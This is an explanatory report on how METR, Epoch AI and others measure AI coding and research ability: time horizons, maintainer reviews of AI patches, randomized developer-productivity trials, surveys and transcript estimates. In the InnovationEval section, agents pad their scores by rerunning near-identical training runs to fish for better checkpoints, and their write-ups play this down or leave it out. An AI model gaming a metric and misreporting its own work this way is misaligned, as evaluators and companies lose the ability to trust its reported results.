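Nathan Witkin rejects the other benchmarks as confirmation of METR's trend. In a reply published by Transformer, a newsletter on AI, he points out that many of their human completion times are also guesses, that their tasks are also unrealistic, and that developers train hard for all of them. This is a fair objection to treating a similar doubling time in contest mathematics as independent evidence. But it doesn't weaken the finding that horizons differ enormously between kinds of work, because flaws shared by all the benchmarks would be unlikely to produce those differences.

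Even within software, models look more capable on tidy tasks than they would in real work. METR rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make real work harder than a test. In January 2026, Witkin argued in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* that the results on the messiest half of the tasks should have been the headline result, because no model in the 2025 data had succeeded on more than 30% of those tasks.

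### What the errors do to the growth rate

The horizon doubled more than 14 times between GPT-2, at two seconds, and Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. If METR had overstated only Opus 4.6's horizon, by a factor of 2.3, the error would account for 1.2 of those doublings, or about 8%. If METR had overstated every horizon by that factor, the doubling time would be unchanged, but at the current pace models would reach each horizon a little over four months later than the chart shows.

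The long-run growth rate is therefore METR's firmest measurement on its suite. The faster pace of the last two years is less certain. Time horizons doubled fewer than four times between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, so the same 2.3-fold error would account for nearly a third of the apparent progress. Cunningham has warned that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025, because most of the long tasks have no measured human times. ErnestScribbler notes that if METR gave the harder tasks to its strongest people, their times would make long tasks look too short and hide some of the growth. Testing this would require data that ErnestScribbler has requested and METR has not released.

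The growth rate also depends on how the time horizon is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task on which an AI is more reliable than the people METR timed. Those people also fail more often as tasks get longer. By this definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period.

Steady growth in the past does not determine how time horizons will grow in the future. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted four growth patterns that matched the past data equally well but gave very different forecasts. Moss also concluded that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, whereas most of METR's own alternative analyses made them longer still. The curve behind these estimates has only two adjustable numbers, so results on very hard tasks can shift its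 estimate for easy ones, and METR calls the 80% figure something of an afterthought. The 80% figure deserves less trust than the 50% one because specialists disagree even about the direction of its error.

Estimates of a single model's 50% horizon are rough. METR put Claude Opus 4.5's at 4 hours 49 minutes, but Thomas Kwa, who wrote the January note, had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between two models are somewhat more reliable because both tend to fail the same tasks, but Kwa sees little point in caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% ahead of the last one.

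The raw results can be more informative than the fitted time horizon. By Cotra's count, the suite had 19 tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. That is good evidence that the model could sometimes do well-specified software work that takes a skilled person more than a working day, whether its time horizon was seven hours or 12.

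## Open-ended work judged by people

A program scores each task in METR's original time-horizon suite. Much skilled work can't be scored that way, so METR and Epoch AI have also had people read what AI models produce. The readers have generally rated the work lower than automatic scoring did.

### Why automatic scoring favors tidy tasks

A program can grade a piece of work only if someone has put the standard of success into a form that a computer can check. For some jobs this is easy. In one coding task that METR has used, the goal is to write a function that extracts a section of text without splitting an emoji, which can consist of several characters in the computer's memory. The programmer who originally did the job wrote 26 test cases for it. In one of them, the function has to return "hel" as the first three characters of "hello". No comparable test can check whether the documentation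 is clear or whether another programmer could easily maintain the code.

Benchmarks tend to use tasks with precise instructions and a checkable result, and AI developers also train their models on such tasks. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This is simplest when a program can assign the reward. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, and Newsroom America gives the example of choosing a new research direction. METR's *Research Update* (2025) suggested that this may make models better at work a program can grade than at other work. Benchmark scores would then overstate how useful the models are.

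Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI found that tests from open-source projects sometimes check for one specific change rather than whether the problem is solved, so a good solution that uses a different approach can fail. Expert readers can catch both kinds of error, but they are slow and expensive and disagree with one another.

### Code that passes the tests but isn't ready to use

The maintainers of an open-source project decide whether to merge submitted code into the official version. In a 2025 study, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 coding tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks came from METR's randomized trial of developer productivity and had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. METR hid the original authors' tests from the model. The model's code passed all of them in 38% of runs (±19 percentage points). METR's researchers then read one submission for each of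 15 tasks and judged that none could be merged without substantial extra work.

Only four of the 15 submissions passed the hidden tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had inadequate documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. Two had other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code, and one did not do its core job properly. METR roughly estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a submission that passed, about a third of the time the whole task originally took.

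METR estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon at about 50 minutes. By METR's logistic formula, a model with that time horizon should succeed on about 40% of tasks that take a person 1.3 hours. The model passed the tests about as often as predicted, so the jobs were not unusually hard compared with METR's suite. Its code was not ready to merge mostly because it did not meet requirements that the tests did not cover.

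METR (2026) followed this up in March with a larger study in which real maintainers did the reviewing. It used SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark of 500 problems that users and developers had reported in open-source projects. Four active maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) for 95 of the problems, written by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches. METR included the other 31 to see whether the tests were rejecting good work, and found that they had done so on only one of 27 problems.

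The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before. METR did not tell them which patches came from AI. They would have merged only 68% of the human-written patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. The averages below are calculated from METR's published counts.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
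| AI attempts that passed the tests | 56% |
| AI attempts that maintainers would merge | 21% |
| Passing AI patches that maintainers would merge | 37% |
| Human patches that maintainers would merge | 68% |
| Merge rate of passing AI patches, relative to the human rate | 55% |

METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches even after this adjustment. The adjustment is uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches. The true acceptance rate for human patches could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR did not include this uncertainty in its confidence intervals. The adjusted figure for AI patches could therefore be as low as 46% or as high as 68%. If maintainers would merge 37% of passing patches, as the larger study found, a sample of four like the one in the 2025 result would contain no acceptable patches about one time in six.

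The reasons for rejection changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches failed to solve the reported problem. Claude Opus 4 got only a few more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but on many problems where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, reviewers criticized only Opus 4's code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed about as many tests as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 but wrote noticeably worse code.

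Some of the study's conditions worked against the models. Each had one attempt at a problem and received no reviewer comments, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Other conditions helped the models. METR asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which had been the most common fault in the 2025 submissions, and the patches were small. The human versions changed about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study.

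It is unclear whether the gap between the models' test scores and the rate at which maintainers accept their work is growing. Test scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year faster than acceptance rates, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR kept only the models that had led the benchmark at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, acceptance rates rose faster than test scores. The newest models in the study are from September 2025, so it cannot show how the much stronger models of late 2026 would do.

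### Judging research choices

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues includes tasks that depend much more on judgment than fixing a reported bug does, and that bear on whether AI could do AI research. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's report on MIT Technology Review's coverage.

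The coverage of the design task reports that METR's staff did not consider any AI-designed evaluation useful. It also reports that METR graded models of a year ago as "clearly below the bar" and newer ones such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar". Both can be true if a design can clear the bar without being good enough for METR to use. The grades are the better guide to progress, since a count of zero useful designs doesn't show improvement that stops short of usefulness.

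However, grades like these cannot yield a growth rate, because nobody can say how many times better "borderline above" is than "clearly below". Researchers can calculate a doubling time for time horizons because those are measured in minutes. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

METR had seen a similar gap within a single model in June, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested could solve. On a more open-ended research task, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. In September, METR gave Mythos 5.1 a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report. Both tests were access-based,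 and METR (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary of the second.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI has tested whether AI can carry out a machine learning research project from start to finish. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, in which agents try to discover a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they have never seen. The paper's technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 a strong existing method to beat and 3,000 GPU-hours each, without internet access. The agents had to come up with ideas, implement them, analyze the results and decide what to try next.

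Epoch AI measured success as a share of SDPO's gain over the existing method:

share of gain = (agent's score − baseline score) / (SDPO's score − baseline score)

GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain over the existing method. If the existing method scored 50 and SDPO scored 60, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol's would score 51.5. On a generous reading, the figure was 35%, but the method made training much slower. Epoch AI therefore compared methods after similar amounts of training time, which lowered the figure to 15%. Even that 15% seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

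Both agents also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs. Training is partly random, so scores vary between runs of the same method, and reporting the best of ten runs overstates the score by about one and a half standard deviations on average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (copies of a model saved during training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

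InnovationEval's numerical score alone would have led to the wrong conclusion. Epoch AI's researchers had to read the agents' transcripts and code to find the reruns and borrowed ideas. A company using these agents for research would have to do the same checking, which would take up some of the time it hoped to save.

Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so Epoch AI could no longer test whether they would invent the method, only whether they could carry it out. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Claude Fable 5.1 gave up on implementing it after several failed experiments. None of the models that remembered the paper matched its result, and neither did Fable 5 when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas, not just having them, is still a bottleneck.

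The test covers only one technique, and Epoch AI chose one that had already worked. Most research ideas fail, and a capable human team with the same budget and no hint might not have matched SDPO either. The 15% is therefore relative to a human success, a higher standard than a typical human attempt. Owen and Bye plan to repeat the method with more cases, and they say recent models score far better than those of a year earlier would have.

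*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) avoided memorized answers by using two research questions with unpublished answers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. These agents were weaker at research than at programming, while those in Epoch AI's test also struggled to make a known method work. The difference may reflect only the choice of problems, since one study used two questions and the other used one technique. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that the benchmarks behind talk of self-improving AI cover only narrow, verifiable tasks, and that AI research is broader.

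### How far to trust the graders

In several of these studies, the graders judged the kind of work they do themselves. METR's researchers, who design evaluations for a living, scored the models' designs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's own staff do. No model reached the level Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two ranked highest on its Capabilities Index. Kirgis and colleagues had the people who originally worked on the questions do the grading.

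Such graders know the work better than anyone else and can spot a useless result that looks competent. They may also mark down good work because they would have done it differently or because they know a machine produced it. METR's March study shows how to limit these problems by using outside reviewers, hiding who wrote each patch and including human patches. Maintainers rejected 63% of the passing AI patches, but they also rejected a third of the human ones, which readers would not have known without the comparison. A finding that no AI-designed evaluation was useful is also hard to interpret without a human comparison, because researchers discard many of their colleagues' proposals too.

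Even with better graders, small samples would make improvements between models hard to detect. If experts would accept 20% of one model's work and 30% of its successor's, an evaluator would need about 290 graded pieces of work from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. METR's four maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches from five models, or about 59 per model.

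## The randomized trials of developer productivity

In a 2025 trial, METR timed experienced programmers as they did some of their own work with AI and some without. They were slower with AI. METR began a second trial that August, but by then many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and METR does not trust the result.

### The design of the 2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to its code. The projects were about ten years old and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. In *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, a talk about the trial, Becker (2025) said the participants ranked about third, on average, among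 their projects' contributors.

Each developer listed tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a reported bug or adding a feature, and split up any that would take more than two hours. After the developer forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI on it. Developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 with AI forbidden, and spent an average of two hours on each.

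METR paid developers $150 an hour whether or not a job allowed AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or 3.7 Sonnet. On the other jobs, they could use a search engine but no generative AI, including autocomplete tools such as GitHub Copilot. Developers recorded their screens and reported how long each job took, including any changes a reviewer asked for.

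METR defined the tasks before assigning them because AI can inflate other measures of output. Earlier field experiments counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can both rise without anyone getting more done, for instance if AI writes wordier code.

To estimate the effect, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation to the data:

log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F

T is the time a job took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The percentage change in time due to AI is e<sup>β</sup> − 1. Including F adjusts for differences in job length, which mattered because the jobs that allowed AI happened to be slightly harder. Developers had forecast 116 minutes without AI for those jobs and 106 for the others. Jobs took 34% longer with AI allowed in the raw averages, and 19% longer after the adjustment, with a 95% confidence interval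 from 2% to 39%.

### What developers believed

METR asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to predict the result, and asked the developers for their estimates before and after the trial. Almost everyone expected the opposite of what the trial found.

| Source | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
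| Developers' estimate afterward | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The developers believed afterward that AI had reduced the time they needed by 20%, but METR measured a 19% increase.

The developers' forecasts of how long jobs would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. They could also tell where AI would help more, since it did not slow them on the jobs where they had forecast the largest savings. But they were wrong about the overall effect, and weeks of practice barely corrected them. They still thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, an error of about 39 percentage points. Anyone who asks programmers how much time AI saves them has to allow for an error of that size.

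### Looking for the cause

Being allowed to use AI slowed developers down, which is odd because they could always choose not to use it. Becker at first suspected a fault in the experiment. METR's staff labeled 143 hours of screen recordings in intervals of about ten seconds to see where the time went. With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They were also idle somewhat more often.

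Becker and colleagues then checked 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. One was that developers kept using AI when it wasn't saving them time because they believed it was. Another was that they knew their projects so well that AI had little to add, and the slowdown was larger on tasks where they rated themselves highly experienced. The projects were also large and complex, and much of what a programmer needed to know about them was not written down. The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and 56% of the developers said they often had to make major changes to the code they accepted.

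The evidence did not support six possible explanations for the slowdown. Developers rarely cheated, as METR found AI use in only three of 54 labeled recordings of jobs that forbade it. Errors in the reported times did not explain the slowdown either. On jobs with usable recordings, it was 25% by the length of the recording and 24% by the developer's own report. Developers who finished every assigned job still took 21% longer with AI.

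The evidence on the other nine was mixed or missing. For instance, developers wrote 47% more code per forecast hour on the jobs where they had AI, so they may have done more work on those jobs. But that difference could easily be due to chance, and the developers who said their jobs had grown were slowed less than the rest. Some developers may also have accepted slower work because it was more comfortable. After the trial, 69% kept using Cursor, and several described work with AI as less effort. METR warns against relying on any one of these checks, because splitting 246 jobs into subgroups leaves few in each.

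### Objections to the trial

The most common objection is that 16 developers are too few. Becker agrees that a small study should change people's views only modestly. The lower end of the interval, a 2% slowdown, is close to no effect. The calculation also treats the 246 jobs as independent, although each developer did about 15 of them and someone who uses AI badly probably does so on many jobs. The evidence is therefore firmer for these 16 than for experienced developers in general. Three quarters of them were slower with AI, so the result did not come from one or two extreme cases. But METR has very little data on any one person. The interval for one participant's jobs ran from 40% less time with AI to 200% more.

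Critics also argued that the developers did not know how to use the tools. Nearly all had used chatbots, but only 44% had used Cursor before. Those who had were slowed about as much as the rest, and developers did not improve over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. The only developer with more than 50 hours of experience was faster with AI. Becker and colleagues mention that this could mean the skill takes a long time to learn, or that this developer's ability to work without AI had faded. One developer is too little evidence to decide, and METR lists skill among the explanations whose role is unclear.

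Paying developers by the hour could have removed their incentive to hurry. This would bias the result only if they wasted more time with AI than without it, and Becker saw no convincing sign of that in the recordings.

METR was the first to raise the objection that its result might not extend beyond large, mature projects. Becker and colleagues wrote that their findings are consistent with AI greatly speeding up work on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. They did not claim that their developers represented most software work, though some readers read the 19% slowdown that way.

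One participant, the only active maintainer of jsdom, described how the time was lost. The project imitates much of a web browser in about a million lines of code. The maintainer did 19 jobs over about a month of weekends, nine of them with AI allowed. One of those nine, writing a large batch of tests, took four hours and 20 minutes instead of the forecast hour. The AI ignored the conventions in neighboring files, so the maintainer had to check each test and keep refining the instructions. After enough refinement, the AI would produce three or four good tests in a row, then go badly wrong, and the maintainer would have to start a new session. On another job, a Google model kept trying to add a constant that is not in the official web standard.

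The maintainer found this work more engaging than writing similar tests by hand, but doubted that it was faster. Without AI, the job was simply to write code in a familiar project. The maintainer also thought Cursor's agent was easy to learn, and so doubted that inexperience explained much of the slowdown.

### How the follow-up broke down

METR started the second trial to see whether newer tools had changed the result. The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks in 143 projects. The new developers came from a wider mix of projects, some small or recently started. METR cut developers' pay to $50 an hour. By then, programmers had begun to use agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

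METR (2026) published these estimates in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI allowed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Follow-up, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Follow-up, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both follow-up intervals include zero, so neither result alone rules out that AI made no difference. The gap between the first two rows is more informative because it is a little over two standard errors, by a rough calculation from the intervals, and chance alone would seldom produce a gap that large. Better tools are the obvious explanation, but only ten of the original 16 developers came back, and the lower pay may have changed which tasks they offered.

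The new developers' result is harder to explain. They apparently saved less time than the returning developers, but they should have saved more if AI helps less on large, old projects.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, called the new data "an unreliable signal" of AI's current effect. A growing share of developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another compared working without AI again to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber.

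A simple example shows how much this can hide. Suppose all of a developer's tasks take equally long by hand. On 30% of them AI would save 60% of the time, and the developer withholds every one. On the remaining 70%, AI saves 5%. METR would see only the second group and measure a saving of 5%, but the true saving across all the developer's work is

0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 5% = 21.5%

Randomization does not fix this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit. A larger sample does not fix it either, since ten thousand tasks chosen this way would still give an estimate of 5%, only a more precise one. The error grows if the withheld tasks are also longer. If each took twice as long by hand as the others, they would make up 46% of the developer's hours and the true saving would be about 30%.

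The real bias may be smaller than in the example. METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld at least some tasks, not the share of tasks withheld, and METR thinks the problem affected only a minority of developers and a minority of tasks. It also thinks its estimates probably understate the speedup, and that the data are only very weak evidence of how large the speedup is.

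The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. One participant reported that they did not submit jobs that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. They also left out large, open-ended work because it was hard to describe as a two-hour task.

The follow-up's other faults could bias its results in different directions. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks that forbade AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the slowest ones, the work without AI looks faster than it was, which again understates the time AI saved. Developers often did something else while an agent ran, and then found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. That error could make AI look either faster or slower. Some also said that AI changed which tasks they chose and the quality of the finished work, which time alone does not capture. METR (2026) later asked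 about value and speed separately in a survey.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the follow-up data that METR released. Over the whole sample, AI saved 6% of the time. It saved 12% on tasks where developers had predicted it would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. The developer who gained most saved about 25%. Assuming that half the tasks and developers were missing and that the missing ones resembled the best cases in the data, TFD estimated a saving of about 20%.

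That figure is an illustration. TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large difference, and the calculation assumes that half the tasks are missing, which is more than METR reported. The calculation could also err in the other direction, because it assumes that no missing task benefited much more than the best ones in the sample. If a job takes 20 hours without AI and two with it, AI saves 90% of the time, far more than in any of TFD's estimates.

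### A trial that everyone will join

In February, METR listed several ways to fix the design, each with a drawback. Shorter and better-paid experiments would make it easier to persuade people to follow the rules. Assigning each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it would stop them from choosing tasks to suit the condition, but even more people would refuse to work without AI, and the comparison would be less precise. METR could also give every participant the same task, which would be less realistic than their own work but would prevent them from withholding tasks.

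METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on November 30, 2026, describes a pilot in which each participant had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster. METR randomly gave each participant one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

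Everyone in the pilot got an AI, so nobody had a reason to stay away. But this means the pilot measures only the speedup from one model to the next, and cannot show how much faster people work with AI than without it. METR could in principle multiply these speedups together over several generations of models, but only if the speedup were similar on other kinds of work. Making a program run faster is a favorable case for AI, because the AI can keep testing its work against a single number. Opus 4.6 was already strong at such problems in METR's time-horizon suite.

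### Slower developers and longer time horizons

The slowdown seemed to contradict METR's own research. In March 2025, while most of the trial's participants were taking part, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest time horizon on METR's graph, at 50 minutes. Many participants used that model on tasks of one or two hours, and it slowed them down.

Both results can be true because a time horizon allows for failure and leaves out the cost of dealing with it. Suppose a developer can do a job by hand in T minutes. Instructing an AI and checking its work takes c minutes, and the AI succeeds with probability q. A successful attempt still needs r minutes of repairs, and after a failure the developer does the whole job by hand. Trying the AI first saves time on average only if

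c < q(T − r)

METR's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from the trial's projects gives rough values of T = 78 minutes, q = 0.38 and r = 26 minutes. The right-hand side is then 0.38 × 52, or about 20 minutes. A developer who spent longer than that writing prompts, waiting and reading the model's code would have done better without the model's help.

Developers can often salvage part of a failed attempt. METR estimated that the 15 submissions it reviewed, including the failures, needed an average of 42 minutes of repairs, which would raise the break-even point to 36 minutes. But its researchers had the correct human solution to compare against, while developers in the trial first had to find out what was wrong.

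Becker has suggested that an AI might need to be right 95% to 99% of the time before developers could accept its work without careful checking. This is a guess, but it would explain how a model's time horizon could rise steeply as it went from nearly always failing to succeeding half the time, without saving an expert any time. Becker also points out that the parts of a job depend on one another. If an AI does the first part quickly but can't do the second, the developer must work out what the AI did before continuing, and may be better off doing both parts alone.

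A third explanation is that METR's time horizons are based on how long newcomers to a project take, whereas the trial's developers knew their own code. The test on the 18 jobs supports this less than one might expect. If the maintainers worked five times as fast as newcomers, as METR's staff did on METR's own code, their 78-minute jobs would have counted as six and a half hours on the time-horizon scale. A model with a 50-minute horizon should then have solved about one in nine. It solved more than a third, but this is weak evidence because there were only 18 jobs, and they were chosen because they came with good tests.

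The tools also differed. METR's agents work through a task by themselves and use a large number of tokens, while a typical request in Cursor used a few thousand. The developers in the trial probably could not use some of the ability that METR measured.

The trial also covers mostly February and March 2025, whereas the time horizon is measured repeatedly as new models come out. By November 2025 the leading horizon had grown from 50 minutes to nearly five hours. Over roughly the same period, the returning developers went from taking more time with AI to apparently taking less. Their improvement fits the trend in horizons, but a given increase in the horizon does not produce a fixed speedup. METR noted in January 2026 that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI takes over. Even if an AI needs help half as often, its remaining failures are likely to be more complicated and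 take longer to fix.

Faster work on individual tasks may not lead to much more finished software. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools raised coding productivity, but output rose by less. With AI agents, reviews took longer and reviewers sent more of the code back for changes. METR's trials counted the time developers spent responding to reviewers but not the reviewers' own time, so a tool that moved work from developers to reviewers would look better than it was.

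Studies that measure different outcomes will keep producing different answers. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 measures of productivity or related outcomes, of which a typical study used five. To estimate a speedup from a model's time horizon, METR would need to know how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code themselves when they work with that model. The first trial collected this kind of data, but for the tools of early 2025.

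## Surveys and records of real use

METR's second trial broke down because too many developers refused to work without AI. Surveys and records of finished work avoid that problem, since nobody has to give up AI to take part. But they have no comparison group, so a person or a model has to guess how the work would have gone without AI.

### Asking people what AI adds

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. It used a convenience sample, recruiting people it could easily reach through GitHub, university directories, X and its staff's contacts. About 2% of those it emailed responded. Respondents had been programming for 12 years on average but using AI agents for only seven months.

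Most surveys ask people how much faster AI makes them. METR also asked how much more valuable AI had made their work, because the two can differ widely. Suppose a researcher would normally spend an eight-hour day on one analysis. With AI, the analysis takes four hours, and the researcher spends the other four on a dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The day's output would have taken 28 hours without AI, a speedup of 3.5 times. If the dashboard is worth a quarter as much as the analysis, the day's output is worth only 1.25 times as much as the analysis alone.

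The survey showed the same pattern. The median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, but the median gain in value was 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. One version asked how many months it would take without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement. METR had expected the second version to produce larger answers, because splitting work between people is inefficient, but found no clear sign that it did.

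Respondents also estimated their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR's first trial, which was under way in March 2025, measured a slowdown among experienced developers.

METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group. They know that developers in the 2025 trial overestimated their gains, so METR suggests they may have lowered their own estimates, either correctly or too far. It also suggests that their work may differ from other people's, or that they may be less able to switch to the kinds of task where AI helps most. METR leans weakly toward the view that staff lowered their estimates correctly, but the survey cannot distinguish this from lowering them too far, since both would produce low answers.

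METR also examined the seven people who had reported gains of ten times or more on at least two of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others described abilities that did not match METR's impression of what agents can do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR suspected that the gain was more in quantity than in value. METR knew too little about the other two to judge.

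The median respondent would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence of large gains because a model estimated the salaries, some answers exceeded the respondent's whole salary, and employers rather than workers receive most of the value. It recommends that companies running such surveys also ask managers, and it wants to question the same people again later to see whether their forecasts come true.

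### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Coding agents leave a transcript of everything the user asked for and everything the agent did. METR collected 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had produced with Claude Code in January 2026. For each person and day, it calculated

time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

METR measured time spent with AI by dividing the day into ten-minute windows and counting those in which the person had typed a message. Each window counted once, even if the person was running several agents. The measure is rough because it misses long stretches of silent reading and counts a ten-second message as ten minutes.

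GPT-4o first shortened each transcript but kept the code changes. GPT-5 then estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful output without AI. METR told GPT-5 to ignore failed requests, abandoned work and time spent setting up agents. On 34 transcripts for which staff had also estimated the time, GPT-5's estimates were usually within a factor of two to three of theirs.

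The seven people's factors ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR calls these soft upper bounds on how much AI raised their productivity, because most of the known errors inflate them. The model's time estimates were usually longer than the staff's. It tended to count a session as successful if the person closed it without complaint, and it did not account for work that a later session undid. Staff also specialize, so they would have finished many of these jobs faster than a generic engineer. When several of them estimated their own daily savings, every estimate was lower than the calculated figure.

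People also use AI for work they would otherwise skip. In a sample of eight code submissions from one person, such work made up about 47% of the time the submissions were estimated to take without AI. Transcripts also leave out the rest of the workday. Someone who spends four hours coding four times as fast and four hours in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall, even if all the extra code is useful.

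The person with the highest factor ran an average of more than two main agents at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR's 2025 trial had developers do one job at a time, so it may have understated what AI can do for people who run several agents. But this pattern comes from seven people, and jobs done in parallel may be less important.

### OpenAI's public code

Epoch AI applied METR's method to outsiders' work, using the public code of OpenAI's Codex agent. It studied 41 core contributors and asked three models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, how long each accepted code change would have taken one engineer without AI. It took the middle estimate for each change and added up each person's hours per day.

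| Quarter | Days worked, all contributors | Days with over 24 hours of estimated work |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2025 (from mid-April) | 101 | 2.0% |
| Q3 2025 | 422 | 0.7% |
| Q4 2025 | 578 | 1.0% |
| Q1 2026 | 913 | 5.1% |
| Q2 2026 (to mid-June) | 844 | 8.2% |

Days with more than 24 hours of estimated work are hard to explain without AI, provided the estimates are right. Epoch AI's headline comparison is between 2% and 8% of days, but the 2% represents only two days. The longer record is more informative. The share of such days stayed at or below 1% for the second half of 2025, then rose sharply in early 2026.

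The three models ranked the changes almost identically, but on a typical change the highest estimate of its size was 2.5 times the lowest. The share of days above the fixed 24-hour threshold therefore depends heavily on which model makes the estimates, while the rise over time depends on it much less. Epoch AI also had only the finished code, not the transcripts, so METR's check against human estimates does not apply to its estimates. Like METR, it treats the result as an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI these engineers would have built less or built something different.

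### From merged code to research output

In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to use one published number to estimate how much more research Anthropic's staff were producing. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024.

Kwa started with a standard economic formula that treats research output as a product of code and everything else a researcher does. If AI speeds up only the coding, then

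U = M<sup>s</sup>

where M is the increase in code, s is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and U is the increase in their total output. With M = 8 and s = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

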